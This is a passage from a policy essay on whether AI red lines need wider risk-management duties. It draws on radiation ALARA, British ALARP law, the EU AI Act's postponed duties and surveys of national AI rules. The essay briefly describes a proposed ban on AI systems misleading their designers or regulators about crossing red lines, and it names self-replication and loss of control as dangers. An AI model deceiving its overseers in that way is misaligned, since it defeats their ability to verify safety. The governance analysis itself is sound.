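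The third option is to require an assessment, as one red-line proposal already does. In its example on children's safety, the Global Call for AI Red Lines would ban hidden or manipulative interactions with minors, and would also require child-facing systems to be assessed before release and monitored continuously afterwards. The stated reason is that the harms "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible". The campaign's organisers therefore accept that a ban alone isn't enough for this kind of harm. But the example doesn't cover adults, who can also become dependent on a chatbot.

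Monitoring after release is an important addition to an assessment at launch, which can't measure habits that users haven't formed yet. But a company that studies only its own product will still miss the combined effect of all the products. For decades, US environmental rules addressed a similar problem by telling federal agencies to consider the combined effect of projects that were each minor. However, the underlying law requires an agency to study the damage, not to avoid it, so an agency could find serious cumulative harm, publish the finding and go ahead with the project.

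### Whether red lines draw attention away

Red lines clearly miss much of this harm. The stronger claim, that they also displace government and public attention from it, needs its own evidence. Kasirzadeh warns that focusing solely on decisive scenarios would make people miss risks that build gradually. That is plausible, but she doesn't test it, and people can support red lines without focusing solely on decisive scenarios.

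However, the most relevant experiments suggest that people can worry about AI catastrophe and immediate harms at the same time. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about survival made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

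The experiment is evidence against the idea that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. But it is weak evidence about whether voters relax once they hear that governments have drawn red lines, because a treaty banning a danger may reassure people, whereas a headline about the danger alarms them. It is also weak evidence about ministers, who have to divide limited staff and time. A better experiment would tell half the participants that the treaty had been signed, then ask everyone how much they wanted governments to do about chatbot dependence or lost jobs.

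The Global Call lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of its sample bans deals with jobs. This gap would be evidence that bans displace other action only if governments then did less about employment than they otherwise would have. Bans might even make it easier for governments to address harms the bans don't cover. For example, a regulator that already collects safety reports from AI companies to enforce a red line could also ask them how many of their users have become dependent on chatbots.

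## Combining a hard limit with a duty to go further

People are most likely to read a limit as permission when no other rule applies below it. Radiation protection and British safety law address this by requiring companies that already comply with a limit to keep reducing the danger, unless further precautions would be unreasonable.

### Justification, optimisation and dose limits

Most countries base their radiation rules on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts. Its current recommendations (ICRP, 2007) keep three long-standing principles. The first, justification, requires any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation to do more good than harm. International standards treat frivolous uses, such as radioactive material in toys or jewellery, as unjustified however small the dose, which is much like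 a red line. The second, optimisation, means keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The third sets limits on the dose one person may receive from regulated sources, even if a higher dose would benefit everyone else. These limits don't apply to patients, whose doctors weigh the dose against the benefit of treatment.

Radiation dose is measured in millisieverts, and a chest X-ray delivers about 0.1. For workers, the ICRP recommends a limit of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The United States allows workers 50 every year. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year in both systems.

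Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, with no threshold below which it disappears, so these limits do not separate safe doses from unsafe ones. In 1990 the ICRP complained that people wrongly saw a dose limit as the line between "safe" and "dangerous". The ICRP regards doses above the limit as unacceptable, but lower doses still carry a risk that somebody has to justify and reduce.

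Figures in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) imply that each millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying of cancer. At that rate, a worker who received 50 millisieverts every year for 40 years would have a 10% chance of dying from the radiation. A worker who received 1.6 millisieverts a year, the recent American average, over the same period would have a 0.3% chance. Both would have complied with the US limit. The risk at very low doses is uncertain, because any extra cancers are too few to detect among those people get anyway.

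Optimisation can be unfair, since the cheapest way to reduce the total dose may leave a few people with most of it. Someone who lives near several plants could also exceed the public limit even if the dose from each plant was below it. The ICRP therefore recommends that planners set a dose constraint in advance for each source of radiation, lower than the limit.

### Britain's three regions of risk

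Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a similar scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988. When it revised the document in 1992, HSE noted that the approach was spreading to other major industrial risks. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to workplace risks in general.

The scheme divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually press for further reductions. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE treats the figures as guidelines, so the upper line is less rigid than a dose limit.

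By the same rough estimate of 1 in 20,000 per millisievert, a year of exposure at the ICRP's average limit for workers carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of an eventual fatal cancer, which is at the edge of HSE's intolerable region. A year at the US limit carries a risk of 1 in 400.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling. Part of an underground roadway in a coal mine had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued. The National Coal Board objected to the cost of shoring up all its roadways. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if it shows that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board lost because it hadn't shown this.

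This test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject any precaution that cost even slightly more than it was worth. No court has fixed how much more a company must pay. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two when the risk was low and ten when it was high.

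Suppose 50 people work at a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying in an explosion. An automatic shut-off valve would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing 0.1 deaths on average (50 × 1/10,000 × 20). If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. With a factor of three, the owner must pay up to £600,000 for it, so a £500,000 valve is compulsory even though it costs more than it is worth. A second valve that halved the remaining risk would be worth only £100,000, so the owner would have to pay up to £300,000 for it and could refuse it at £500,000. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 with no further duty, the owner wouldn't have to buy either valve.

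ALARP has a wider scope than ALARA, which covers only radiation. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, British employers must protect workers and the public from the risks of their work in general, so far as is reasonably practicable. This difference is crucial to the objection against red lines. If governments banned self-replicating AI and required developers to keep reducing the risk of self-replication, a developer could still ignore how its companion chatbot affects lonely users, because only a general duty would cover those effects.

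### Whether the duty reduced doses

American nuclear plants have reported their workers' radiation doses for decades. The combined dose of all workers at a reactor is a better guide than the average per worker, because a plant can lower the average by spreading the same work among more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980. Annual report* gives an average combined dose of 7,910 millisieverts per reactor. Doses were unusually high that year, partly because plants were making changes after the accident at Three Mile Island. The average had fallen to 1,990 by 1995, according to the NRC, and was 530 in 2024, according to Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (2026).

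The limit can't explain the 73% fall since 1995, because it stayed at 50 millisieverts a year throughout. In 2024, workers with a measurable dose received an average of 1.6 millisieverts, about 3% of the limit, across all the types of facility that Brock and colleagues covered. Companies may leave a margin without a duty to go further, as the American paper mills did, but the mills stayed much closer to their limits.

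It is harder to say how much of the fall ALARA caused. The NRC's rules mostly just urged plants to follow ALARA until a revision in 1991 made it compulsory. By 1994, when plants had to comply with the revised rules, the combined dose was already about three quarters below its 1980 level. NEA's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the ISOE Programme, 2021* (2025), which covers plants around the world, attributes the long decline in doses to ALARA rules, new technology, better plant design and improved water chemistry. Plants presumably adopted some of these improvements to comply with ALARA, so the causes aren't entirely separate.

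Shorter shutdowns also helped, because refuelling and maintenance expose workers to more radiation. A plant earns nothing while its reactor is off, so it has a commercial reason to finish quickly. In 2010 the average combined dose fell by 14%, which the NRC attributed to an 11% cut in shutdown hours. In 2016 it fell by 24% while shutdown hours fell by only 9%, according to the NRC, so shorter shutdowns would explain little more than a third of that year's drop.

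This record is consistent with the duty working, but it isn't proof, because there is no group of similar plants that had the limit without the duty.

### Costs, vagueness and the regulator's role

The NRC complains that plant operators have often applied ALARA without a reasonable stopping point. Because they feared enforcement, they took almost any precaution they could, even when it barely reduced the dose. The amount they would spend to avoid a given dose varied widely and was generally well above what the NRC considers avoiding that dose to be worth.

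Reducing one risk can also increase another. In *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker entering an area with airborne radioactive material. A respirator and full protective clothing reduce the dose, but the worker moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be more harmful than the radiation.

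Defenders of ALARA reply that this misuses the principle. The International Radiation Protection Association stresses that optimisation does not mean minimisation, since the best option may not have the lowest dose. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks ALARA became a political target because people mistakenly believed that it ignored cost. He wants the NRC to improve the rule rather than abolish it. The combined dose per reactor hardly changed between 2016 and 2024, which suggests that plants had more or less reached a stopping point, although some may have kept spending money with little result.

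The design also depends on a capable regulator. An inspector can check a dose limit by reading the badges workers wear. To judge whether another safeguard is reasonably practicable, the inspector must understand the plant well enough to argue with its engineers about what the safeguard would cost and achieve. In Britain, nuclear operators make this argument in a safety case, and the regulator must judge each plant individually, as Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A regulator without that expertise would tend to accept the company's own figures.

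### Dropping ALARA but keeping the limits

The United States has begun to remove the duty while keeping the limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA as part of a plan to build many more reactors. The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, acted first. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reported on an internal memo that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had initialled on 9 January. The memo described the change as urgent for companies in the department's reactor programmes. A week later a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or modified ALARA, according to *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). By July, however, McDermott and the law firm Pillsbury were reporting that it had.

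On 1 July the NRC proposed to drop ALARA too. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the press release that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged" (NRC, 2026). In late August the NRC was still preparing to adopt the change (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026).

The NRC considered relying on limits alone but decided that the evidence didn't support this, because nobody has established a dose below which the risk of cancer disappears. If there is such a threshold, the NRC thinks it is no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the limit for workers. It instead proposes a "graded approach", in which more precautions become compulsory as doses rise. Nuclear News gives possible trigger levels of 1, 5 and 50 millisieverts a year for measures such as training and individual monitoring.

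Under the NRC's definition, however, these precautions are meant to keep doses within the limit, so a plant far below it would have much less of a duty to go lower. The NRC would also treat compliance with its rules as evidence that a plant had optimised its doses. Critics of red lines fear that regulators will accept compliance as proof of safety, and this proposal comes close to that.

A worker could also receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit. The NRC expects plant operators to keep radioactive releases within 0.1 millisieverts a year, and that level would rise to 0.25, still below the public limit of 1.

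The US limit for workers is higher than the ICRP's partly because of ALARA. According to McDermott, the NRC declined to lower it to 20 millisieverts because workers were already receiving less than that and a change would be expensive. If ALARA ends, the limit will remain at 50 millisieverts without the duty that made it seem strict enough. Higley thinks the United States may then need to adopt the international limit.

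Supporters of the change expect doses to stay low. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies would not "let everything run up to the limits". They have a financial reason to keep doses down, because areas with more radiation need tighter access controls and more surveys. The NRC also points out that plants could keep their existing programmes.

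The NRC expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. It has valued avoiding a millisievert of dose to one person at roughly $500. By that valuation, the harm would exceed the savings if workers' combined dose rose by more than about 19,000 millisieverts a year, which is 28% of the combined dose that Brock and colleagues recorded in 2024. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that even a slight increase in dose might lead workers to demand higher pay, which could cancel out the savings.

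The Department of Energy's sites should provide the first evidence. Their average measurable dose in 2024 was 1% of the limit, according to ORISE's *2024 Summary*. The department has now dropped ALARA. If the average rises while the work and the limit stay the same, that would be good evidence that the duty had been holding doses down.

### Conditions for using this design in AI

A duty to reduce risk requires a way to tell whether the risk has fallen. A radiation worker's badge measures their dose, which regulators can convert into an estimated chance of cancer. Nobody can convert an AI system's score on a self-replication test into a chance of disaster. But some harms from AI products are easier to count, such as conversations with Claude that could severely distort a user's view of reality.

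Regulators also need a way to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Suppose a chatbot has 76,000 of these severe conversations a day, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would prevent half of them. That is about 14 million conversations a year, at $3.60 each. Under the British test, the company would have to install the safeguard unless it could show that $3.60 was grossly disproportionate to the harm of one such conversation. The regulator would have to put a monetary value on that harm, which would be controversial but no stranger than putting one on a millisievert of radiation.

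The calculation breaks down for catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people. It would prevent 100 deaths a year on average, a benefit worth $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the safeguard is worth only $10 million a year. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an accident that has never happened, and a disproportion factor of ten wouldn't make up the difference.

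A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable would mean little if the developer alone decided what that was. As with safety cases, inspectors would need access to the evidence and the power to refuse permission. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies or outside bodies inspect companies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI companies mostly governed themselves, without mandatory and continuous outside oversight.

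British regulators have a partial answer for risks that nobody can quantify. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three regions as applicable to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". Inspectors usually ask whether a company follows recognised good practice before they ask for a calculation. An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to adopt the safeguards that the most careful ones already use, such as strict controls on who can copy a model's weights. To leave out a safeguard, a developer would have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. That would be hard to show if nobody could estimate the risk, so uncertainty would favour keeping the safeguard.

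But good practice comes largely from the industry, and a young industry may have no effective safeguard against a new danger. Copying the most careful company would then achieve little. If nobody can estimate the danger either, regulators still have to decide whether to allow the activity at all. In radiation protection, this decision is called justification, and a red line settles it in advance.

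## Whether AI red-line proposals include wider risk management

Supporters of AI red lines describe a scheme much like the ones for radiation and British workplaces, in which bans cover the worst dangers and other rules cover the rest. If those other rules are part of the plan, the objection is much weaker, because a developer that stayed below every line would still have many obligations.

Five provisions would do most to keep red lines from making everything short of them look acceptable. The first requires developers to prove before release that a system won't cross a line. The second gives them duties for systems that stay below it. The third requires them to report serious incidents, and the fourth commits governments to revising the lines regularly. The fifth states that compliance is not proof of safety. This statement goes further than a savings clause, which only stops people from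 inferring that other conduct is lawful.

The table shows which of these provisions appear in six texts. Two of the texts are the statement that scientists at IDAIS agreed on in Beijing in March 2024 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's site, and the questions and answers from the Global Call for AI Red Lines present the campaign's own case. The Future Society's report on the London meeting of the Athens Roundtable series in December 2025 collects experts' suggestions. The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among the six and comes with a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

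| Text | Proof before release | Duties below the line | Incident reporting | Revision of the lines | Compliance is not proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Yes | Registration and safety spending | No | Scientists will add to the list | No |
| Seoul commitments | Each company judges its own systems | Yes, but voluntary | No | Partly, by each company | No |
| OECD article | Yes | No | Left to later cooperation | No | Partly |
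| Global Call answers | Only an assessment of child-facing systems | Only for child-facing systems; licences and audits left to states | No | No timetable | No |
| Athens Roundtable report | Yes, with outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes, continuously | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, mostly by the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### What the proposals leave out

The strongest part of the supporters' reply is the demand for proof before release. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers. One of its red lines also protects the evidence for the others by prohibiting any AI system from consistently misleading its designers or regulators about how likely it is to cross them.

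IDAIS also wants governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Both requirements would apply even to a developer that never came near a red line. But summaries of a proposal can easily omit such measures. The announcement of the statement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), went through the red lines but described the rest only as "a series of measures" to ensure that nobody crosses them.

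The Athens Roundtable produced the fullest plan. The Future Society reports a strong consensus that outside evaluators should test models before release. Participants also discussed monitoring widely used systems after release, with automated incident reporting and periodic outside checks. Another suggestion was to set milestones below the loss-of-control red lines, so that restrictions would tighten automatically as a system became more capable and developers would have a reason to be careful long before they reached a ban.

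Incident reports would also help governments revise the red lines, since a pattern of incidents may be the first sign that a new ban is needed. The Future Society presents this as a way to turn a fixed list into one that can be updated.

However, most of these ideas had notable support but not everyone's agreement. The participants widely agreed that durable enforcement, including the capacity to verify compliance, could come only after governments had set the red lines and some basic commitments. The OECD article has a similar sequence, in which red lines lay the groundwork for cooperation on incident reporting. Both plans therefore depend on governments staying interested after they sign the bans.

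None of the six texts says outright that compliance isn't proof of safety. The OECD article comes close when it calls red lines "not a complete solution". But it also gives public trust as one of three reasons for red lines, arguing that enforced bans would make people more willing to adopt AI. If that worked, people might trust a medical chatbot partly because governments had banned self-replication, an unrelated danger. The "gold standard" seal proposed by the Athens participants has the same problem. To be accurate, the seal would have to name the dangers inspectors had checked for, which would make it less useful for advertising.

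The EU's code contains a narrower disclaimer, which says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations under the AI Act. A developer that signs the code therefore can't be certain that it has complied with the law, let alone that its model is safe. The Act does, however, give companies a legal presumption that they have met the corresponding requirements if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

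### Three pillars and a gap

The Global Call for AI Red Lines recommends building any future treaty on three pillars: a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee the treaty. None of these is a general duty to manage the risks of systems below the line.

The campaign leaves such duties to national governments, which would license advanced AI systems and conduct mandatory safety audits. Licences could be a very broad safeguard if inspectors refused them to any system with a serious hazard, but inspectors might check only for the banned behaviours. The campaign doesn't say which it has in mind, although it wants broader checks on systems aimed at children.

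Leaving the rest to national law is risky by the campaign's own reasoning. The campaign wants a binding treaty because companies could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules, and governments would compete by lowering their standards. That reasoning applies equally to every duty the treaty leaves out. A government that required thorough testing of ordinary chatbots would still face this competition with the treaty in force.

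The campaigners have reasonable grounds for keeping their proposal narrow. They are trying to get rival governments to agree, and every duty they add gives another government a reason to refuse. They also say that red lines should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so they don't expect the bans to stand alone. Their website gives only a short list of answers, which may leave out measures that a draft treaty would include.

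The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites as a precedent, is evidence for both sides. It consists mainly of a ban, a verification system and an oversight body, and it imposes no general duty to run chemical plants safely. This omission has done little harm, because most industrial countries already had laws on chemical accidents when the convention took effect in 1997. A treaty on AI red lines would take effect with far fewer AI safety laws in place.

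The convention also shows that verification can create duties for activities a treaty doesn't ban. Governments must declare plants that make more than a set amount of certain legal chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. International inspectors may visit these plants. An AI treaty could require governments to declare every model above a certain size and let inspectors test it, whether or not anyone suspected a breach. These requirements could fit within the campaign's three pillars, but negotiators would have to write them into the treaty.

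### The EU's bans and its postponed duties

The EU has combined bans with wider duties in law, so its experience is the best available test of whether that combination withstands political pressure. The European Commission's official summary of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans practices at the highest level. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal, but their makers must, among other duties, manage risks and allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems mostly carry transparency duties, and the Act leaves the remaining systems largely alone. General-purpose models have separate rules.

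These rules were always going to start at different times. In 2026 the EU changed the dates, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* explains.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ninth ban, on sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
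| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It lengthened the gap between the original bans and those duties from 18 months to 34.

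During this gap, an employer generally may not use AI to infer how its staff are feeling, but it may buy software for sorting job applications even if the software doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The seller can truthfully say that the software complies with every part of the Act that currently applies. Laws on discrimination and data protection still cover the software, but a customer who hears only that it complies with the Act may assume that somebody has tested it for bias. Critics of red lines have this sort of misleading assurance in mind.

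In the amending law, the European Union said it had delayed the rules because the technical standards for high-risk systems, the national authorities and the assessment procedures that the Act relies on were all late, which made compliance more of a burden than lawmakers had expected. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how companies should manage quality, only in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

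Bans need less of this preparation. An employer can stop using emotion recognition without a technical standard, while a developer that has to make hiring software sufficiently accurate and fair needs to know how accuracy and fairness will be measured. Bans may therefore tend to come into force before other duties simply because they are easier to put into practice. That would leave a period when little besides the bans applied, even if nobody had lost interest in the other rules.

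The claim that bans displace wider duties is hard to test. If wider duties had a 30% chance of starting on time, whether or not governments adopted a ban first, most bans would take effect without them, as critics predict, even though the bans had displaced nothing. To support the claim, critics would need evidence that the EU was more willing to postpone the high-risk duties because it already had the bans.

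The strongest hint of this is that the same law delayed the high-risk duties and added the ninth ban. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that combined the two, according to a European Union announcement. A member who was uneasy about the delay could tell voters that the same package outlawed apps for making fake nude pictures. But the majority was so large that the delay would probably have passed without the ban.

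Opposition to the high-risk duties also had causes unrelated to the bans. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She complains that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Someone with that view would have wanted to weaken the duties even if the Act had contained no bans.

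The EU also weakened a general duty that applied far below any red line, while raising the number of bans from eight to nine. The duty, which took effect on the same day as the original bans, required every company that provides or uses AI systems professionally to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU said the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones.

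However, the EU kept the rules that matter most for the dangers in the Global Call. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must still assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The EU also widened the supervisory role of its AI Office, which enforces these rules. The postponed duties mainly concern uses such as hiring, education and credit, so the delay has less effect on risks such as self-replicating AI.

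The code of practice for these developers is stricter than the Act's wording. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to set an acceptable level of systemic risk in advance, leave a safety margin, and not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. They must also prepare a safety report for the AI Office before releasing a model. The margin directly addresses the claim that companies move up to the line. But each company sets its own acceptable level of risk and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, although the Act still binds them.

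### Bans and duties in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives a wider view than a single law can. It covers the EU and nineteen countries, leaving out the United States and China because its subject is places where nobody builds the most advanced models. It counts 127 prohibitions among individual provisions collected from laws, guidance, strategies and unfinished bills.

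The researchers also counted 136 provisions on testing AI systems or verifying claims about them. At least on paper, these governments' rules go beyond bans. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting.

About half of the prohibitions are legally binding, but only six of the 136 provisions on testing are (about 4%). Of those six, only two apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the testing provisions involve companies assessing themselves, while only thirty allow for an independent outside assessor.

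The researchers explain this pattern by noting that prohibitions cluster where a country already has a suitable law. It doesn't necessarily show that governments take bans more seriously than the duties that are supposed to accompany them. A government can extend an existing criminal offence to AI-generated images of child abuse fairly easily, but testing an AI model takes specialists and a regulator with the power to demand access. Many countries are building that expertise first and putting off the obligations. Five of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the study have no enforcement powers.

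The same explanation is a problem for red lines, because the worst dangers rarely fit an existing law. Few of the 127 prohibitions deal with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber those on what a system can do by nearly four to one, and few include any way to detect a breach. The researchers asked whether national rules could serve as a basis for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that they largely couldn't.

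When governments do address the same danger, such as loss of control, their rules have little in common. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines oppose AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code specifies when developers should not proceed. A company could satisfy any one of these without knowing whether it satisfied the others.

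The wording of a ban also affects how well compliance indicates safety. Almost all EU prohibitions and most Brazilian ones directly forbid something. Those in Japan and Taiwan mainly require companies to take certain precautions, and a company that takes them has complied even if the harm then happens. Such rules give developers more guidance than a direct ban, but they make compliance especially weak evidence of safety.

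The researchers argue that governments can fill many of the gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI abilities to ban. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, which helps run the red lines campaign, so the argument comes partly from within that campaign. Their approach would reverse the order that the Athens participants preferred, which put red lines first. Countries that already tested models and collected incident reports would know better which lines they needed, and a treaty limited to bans would do less harm because other duties would already exist.

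### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments come closer to the design that supporters describe than the Global Call does. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close their models were to those thresholds, and explain how they would keep the risk below them. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

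The thresholds are therefore part of a continuing process. A company that monitors its distance from a threshold has to keep measuring even when it is well below the line, which makes it harder to treat a single pass as sufficient. The companies also agreed to test their models for new kinds of severe threat and to publish what the models can and can't do, but they did not promise to report incidents to anyone.

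*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

Nearly all of the companies lacked a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, a systematic way to look for dangers not already on their lists, and a specified level of AI ability at which they would pause development. They were weak on both red lines and wider risk management. If they had been using red lines as a substitute for risk management, they should have done well on the red lines.

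The scores are limited evidence because they measure what companies wrote down, and a company might do more or less than its framework promises. Other researchers could also have chosen different criteria or weights. But a company that wants credit for meeting its own thresholds needs to have stated them clearly, and the written text shows whether it has.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites these frameworks as evidence that red lines on AI behaviour already work. Its example is a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of models with a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign acknowledges that companies' definitions need to be stricter and more consistent. Such changes would improve the thresholds, but they would not require companies to look for dangers outside those definitions.

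### Plans that begin with risk management

Other proposals start from general duties and add bans where they seem necessary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took this approach in its AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty is broad, but it is much less demanding than a red line because it leaves that decision to each government and doesn't cover national defence.

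At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risks that has a similar starting point. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. None of these measures depends on a system being close to a red line.

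Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Requiring companies to report near misses would add to existing law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of the EU's rules with California's, which found that neither requires this. Neither set of rules has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The researchers found the same gaps in the other countries they studied. Without a duty to report near misses, a developer could have one every week while staying below every red line, and nobody outside the company would know.

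Guterres wants bans as well as the framework. The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In the same speech he called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. Supporters of red lines say they want a similar combination of bans and wider risk management.

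Wider risk management may be harder to achieve than a list of bans. Governments have to agree on many more details, and Guterres, who gave them a year, leaves office at the end of December 2026. Wider duties also require expertise that many countries lack. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. A small country can support a ban on self-replicating AI without employing anyone who could test for it, but without help it could do little to carry out a duty to assess advanced models.

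Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a simpler safeguard for such countries. She wants buyers of AI to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. Her government wouldn't have to predict the danger or fit it into a list of bans. But it would need to notice the emergency in time, and switching off the model might disrupt banks and hospitals that relied on it.

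The United States has also started from risk management, but relies on voluntary promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, led to a set of deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

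The accord could cover dangers that red lines miss, because an auditor who examines how a company manages risk can look into them. But the companies choose their own auditors, and a voluntary commitment gives the government little power if an auditor finds something alarming. The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If those standards are narrow, a company could meet them, pass its audit and present the result as proof of safety, as critics fear it would do with a red line.

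## Whether agreed limits tighten or loosen over time

A short list of AI bans would be less likely to make people complacent if governments soon added to it. Supporters of red lines have reason to expect this, because a treaty creates officials to run it, inspectors who collect data, and companies that have paid to comply and want their competitors to do the same. All of them make the next agreement easier to reach. Critics can reply that the first agreement reduces the pressure for another, and that anyone who wants a stricter limit must then explain what is wrong with the one governments have just celebrated.

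### Anchoring and focal points

A first number can influence later ones even when it is meaningless, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

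A proposal that AI developers spend 10% of their research budgets on safety might sound ambitious if the first treaty had required 5%, but it would sound like a retreat if the treaty had required the third that the scientists at IDAIS wanted. Anchoring is therefore bad for campaigners who hope to start low and build up, but it also protects a strict limit from a later government that wants to weaken it. The effect is probably smaller in negotiations than in the experiment, because diplomats have experts to advise them and know what their governments want.

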